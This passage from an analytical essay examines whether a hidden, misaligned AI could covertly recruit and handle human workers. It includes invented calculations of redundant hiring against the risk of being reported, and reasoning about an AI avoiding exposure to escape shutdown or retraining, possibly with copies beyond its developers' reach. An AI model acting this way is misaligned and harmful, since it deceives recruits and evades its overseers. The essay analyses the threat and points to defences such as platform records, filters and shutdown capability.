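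The sign shows that at least one person will do a harmless, public job for a client he knows to be an AI. It doesn't show whether workers ask an AI client more questions than a human one, or what they do when a job starts to look wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists workers' informed consent to AI clients among the questions that need research. The survey reports that early measurements of RentAHuman found several kinds of abuse, but says they should be repeated on other platforms before anyone estimates how common abuse is.

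Many tasks can't be divided among several people. If only one clerk can open a safe, recruiting more couriers doesn't help. And if the last step is obviously a crime, the person who performs it will know that, however innocent the earlier steps were, unless the sponsor also deceives him about what he is doing.

The pieces of a divided task have to fit together. Suppose the task takes 50 errands, and each worker has a 95 percent chance of doing his errand properly and a 2 percent chance of reporting something odd. The sponsor can hire extra people for each errand in case one fails. The table assumes that the workers act independently, and all the figures are invented.

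| Workers per errand | Total workers | Chance that every errand gets done | Chance that at least one worker reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 8% | 64% |
| 2 | 100 | 88% | 87% |
| 3 | 150 | 99% | 95% |

With one worker per errand, the plan will almost certainly fail. Hiring more people fixes this, but then someone will almost certainly report the plan. Software can easily track 50 jobs, so an AI could make failure less likely by noticing when workers fail and hiring replacements, though each replacement would be another potential witness.

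One report about one errand may mean nothing to the police, but a single discovery can lead them to the sponsor's other recruits. Cunliffe describes a case reported by Chinese state media in which a foreign operative called "Feige" recruited a low-ranking agent, "Li", online and ran him for several years through the messaging service QQ. Once the authorities had narrowed their investigation, Feige's old messages exposed about forty more suspected spies. State media had an interest in making the security services look effective, but the logic is sound, because sharing a handler makes it practical to run many recruits but also connects them to one another.

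Marketplaces have an advantage over individual workers here because they can see all the jobs a client has posted. RentAHuman also holds the client's money in escrow until the work is finished, which should leave a record of who paid whom. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that filters on such platforms must judge combinations of harmless-looking steps as well as single tasks. This will be difficult because many sets of ordinary errands could serve a bad purpose, and a strict filter would turn away honest clients.

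### Loyalty to a handler who isn't a person

A recruit motivated by a cause or money could presumably work for an AI as he would for a human. This is less certain for a recruit motivated by attachment to his handler. SCSP quotes Richard Moore, then head of the British intelligence service MI6, as calling the bond that lets one person confide in another "stubbornly human".

But people can become attached to someone they know only through text. The woman who shot Sternenko said she fell in love with her contact that way. This is one defendant's account, and the contact may well have been a person, but nothing she described required a person. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers, though they had talked to it for only about ten minutes.

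An AI handler would avoid one weakness of personal loyalty, which is that it is hard to transfer. Zhanna was attached to Claude, so the KGB could not easily have given her to another officer. An AI handler would not have to be replaced because of illness or a posting abroad, and the same invented person could keep writing for as long as the system ran.

The recruit might still discover that he is working for an AI. SCSP warns that someone who learns he has risked his life for a machine may feel betrayed and stop cooperating, but it cites no case. The reaction would probably depend on his motive. A recruit who only wanted the money might carry on. One who loved his handler would learn that the handler had never existed, which is worse than learning that a real handler had lied about who he worked for.

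Research on opinions weakly suggests that discovering the AI sponsor might matter less than SCSP expects. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. But a reader who sees such a label at the start is in a different position from a recruit who learns about the AI after confiding in it for two years.

### Escalation when discovery could end everything

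The recruit's need for protection should limit an AI at least as much as it limits a human service. The KGB could in principle bring a valuable agent to Moscow. An AI has no territory, so it could not keep a promise of safety unless it controlled people or organisations that could shelter a fugitive. Recruits may not realise this in time, just as the Adviser had no way of knowing that Safo's offer of a home in West Germany was worthless.

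There is little sign that AI has a special technique for getting people who agree to small requests to agree to large ones. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, including "commitment escalation". Escalation raised petition signing by 20.6 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the weakest strategy and 23.7 for the strongest, which combined all the others. Choosing escalation over another strategy made only a modest difference, even for an act as easy as signing a petition.

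A sponsor with many replaceable recruits has a reason to push each of them hard. The callers in Russia did so, and they risked little when someone refused. An AI that could hold many conversations with little effort might have the same reason, but a refusal might be much riskier for it. If its developers found out what it was doing, they could shut it down or retrain it, and a single refusal that led back to the system could end all of its operations at once.

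In the earlier calculation, a stranger is worth one point if the sponsor leaves him alone, and asking him to do a dangerous task has an expected value of 6.6 points, with a 40 percent chance that he refuses. Suppose each refusal also has a 5 percent chance of exposing an AI whose whole future is worth 1,000 points to it. The expected loss from exposure is then 0.4 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 20 points, so the AI does better to leave him alone.

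How much the risk of exposure would limit a hidden AI sponsor depends on whether anyone could stop the system. If its developers kept no records, or if copies were running where the developers couldn't reach them, exposure would hurt the AI little more than losing an account hurts a scammer. Good records and a working way to shut the system down would limit the damage after a discovery. They could also make a cautious AI ask for less in the first place, though a reckless or badly informed one might not be deterred.

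### Harm to others

Blowback is a weak limit on human sponsors and would probably be even weaker for an AI. If Perry's story about Jundallah is true, Israel risked its alliance with the United States. An AI has no embassy that an angry government could close, and a misaligned one might disregard harm to the people whose names it used.

Exposed cases would hurt a hidden AI sponsor that needed to recruit for a long time, because each one would make the next candidate slower to believe a stranger online. They would also make hiring harder for honest AI agents and hurt those agents' developers, who would then have a commercial reason to look for the culprit.

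The impersonated organization may have the best chance of noticing a false-flag recruitment. A bank can tell a worried caller within minutes that it has never heard of his handler, and every such call gives it evidence that someone is using its name. Ukrainians already make this kind of check when they ask Shvets whether a summons is real. The check works whether the sponsor is a human or an AI, as long as the recruit looks up the bank's number himself instead of using one from his handler.
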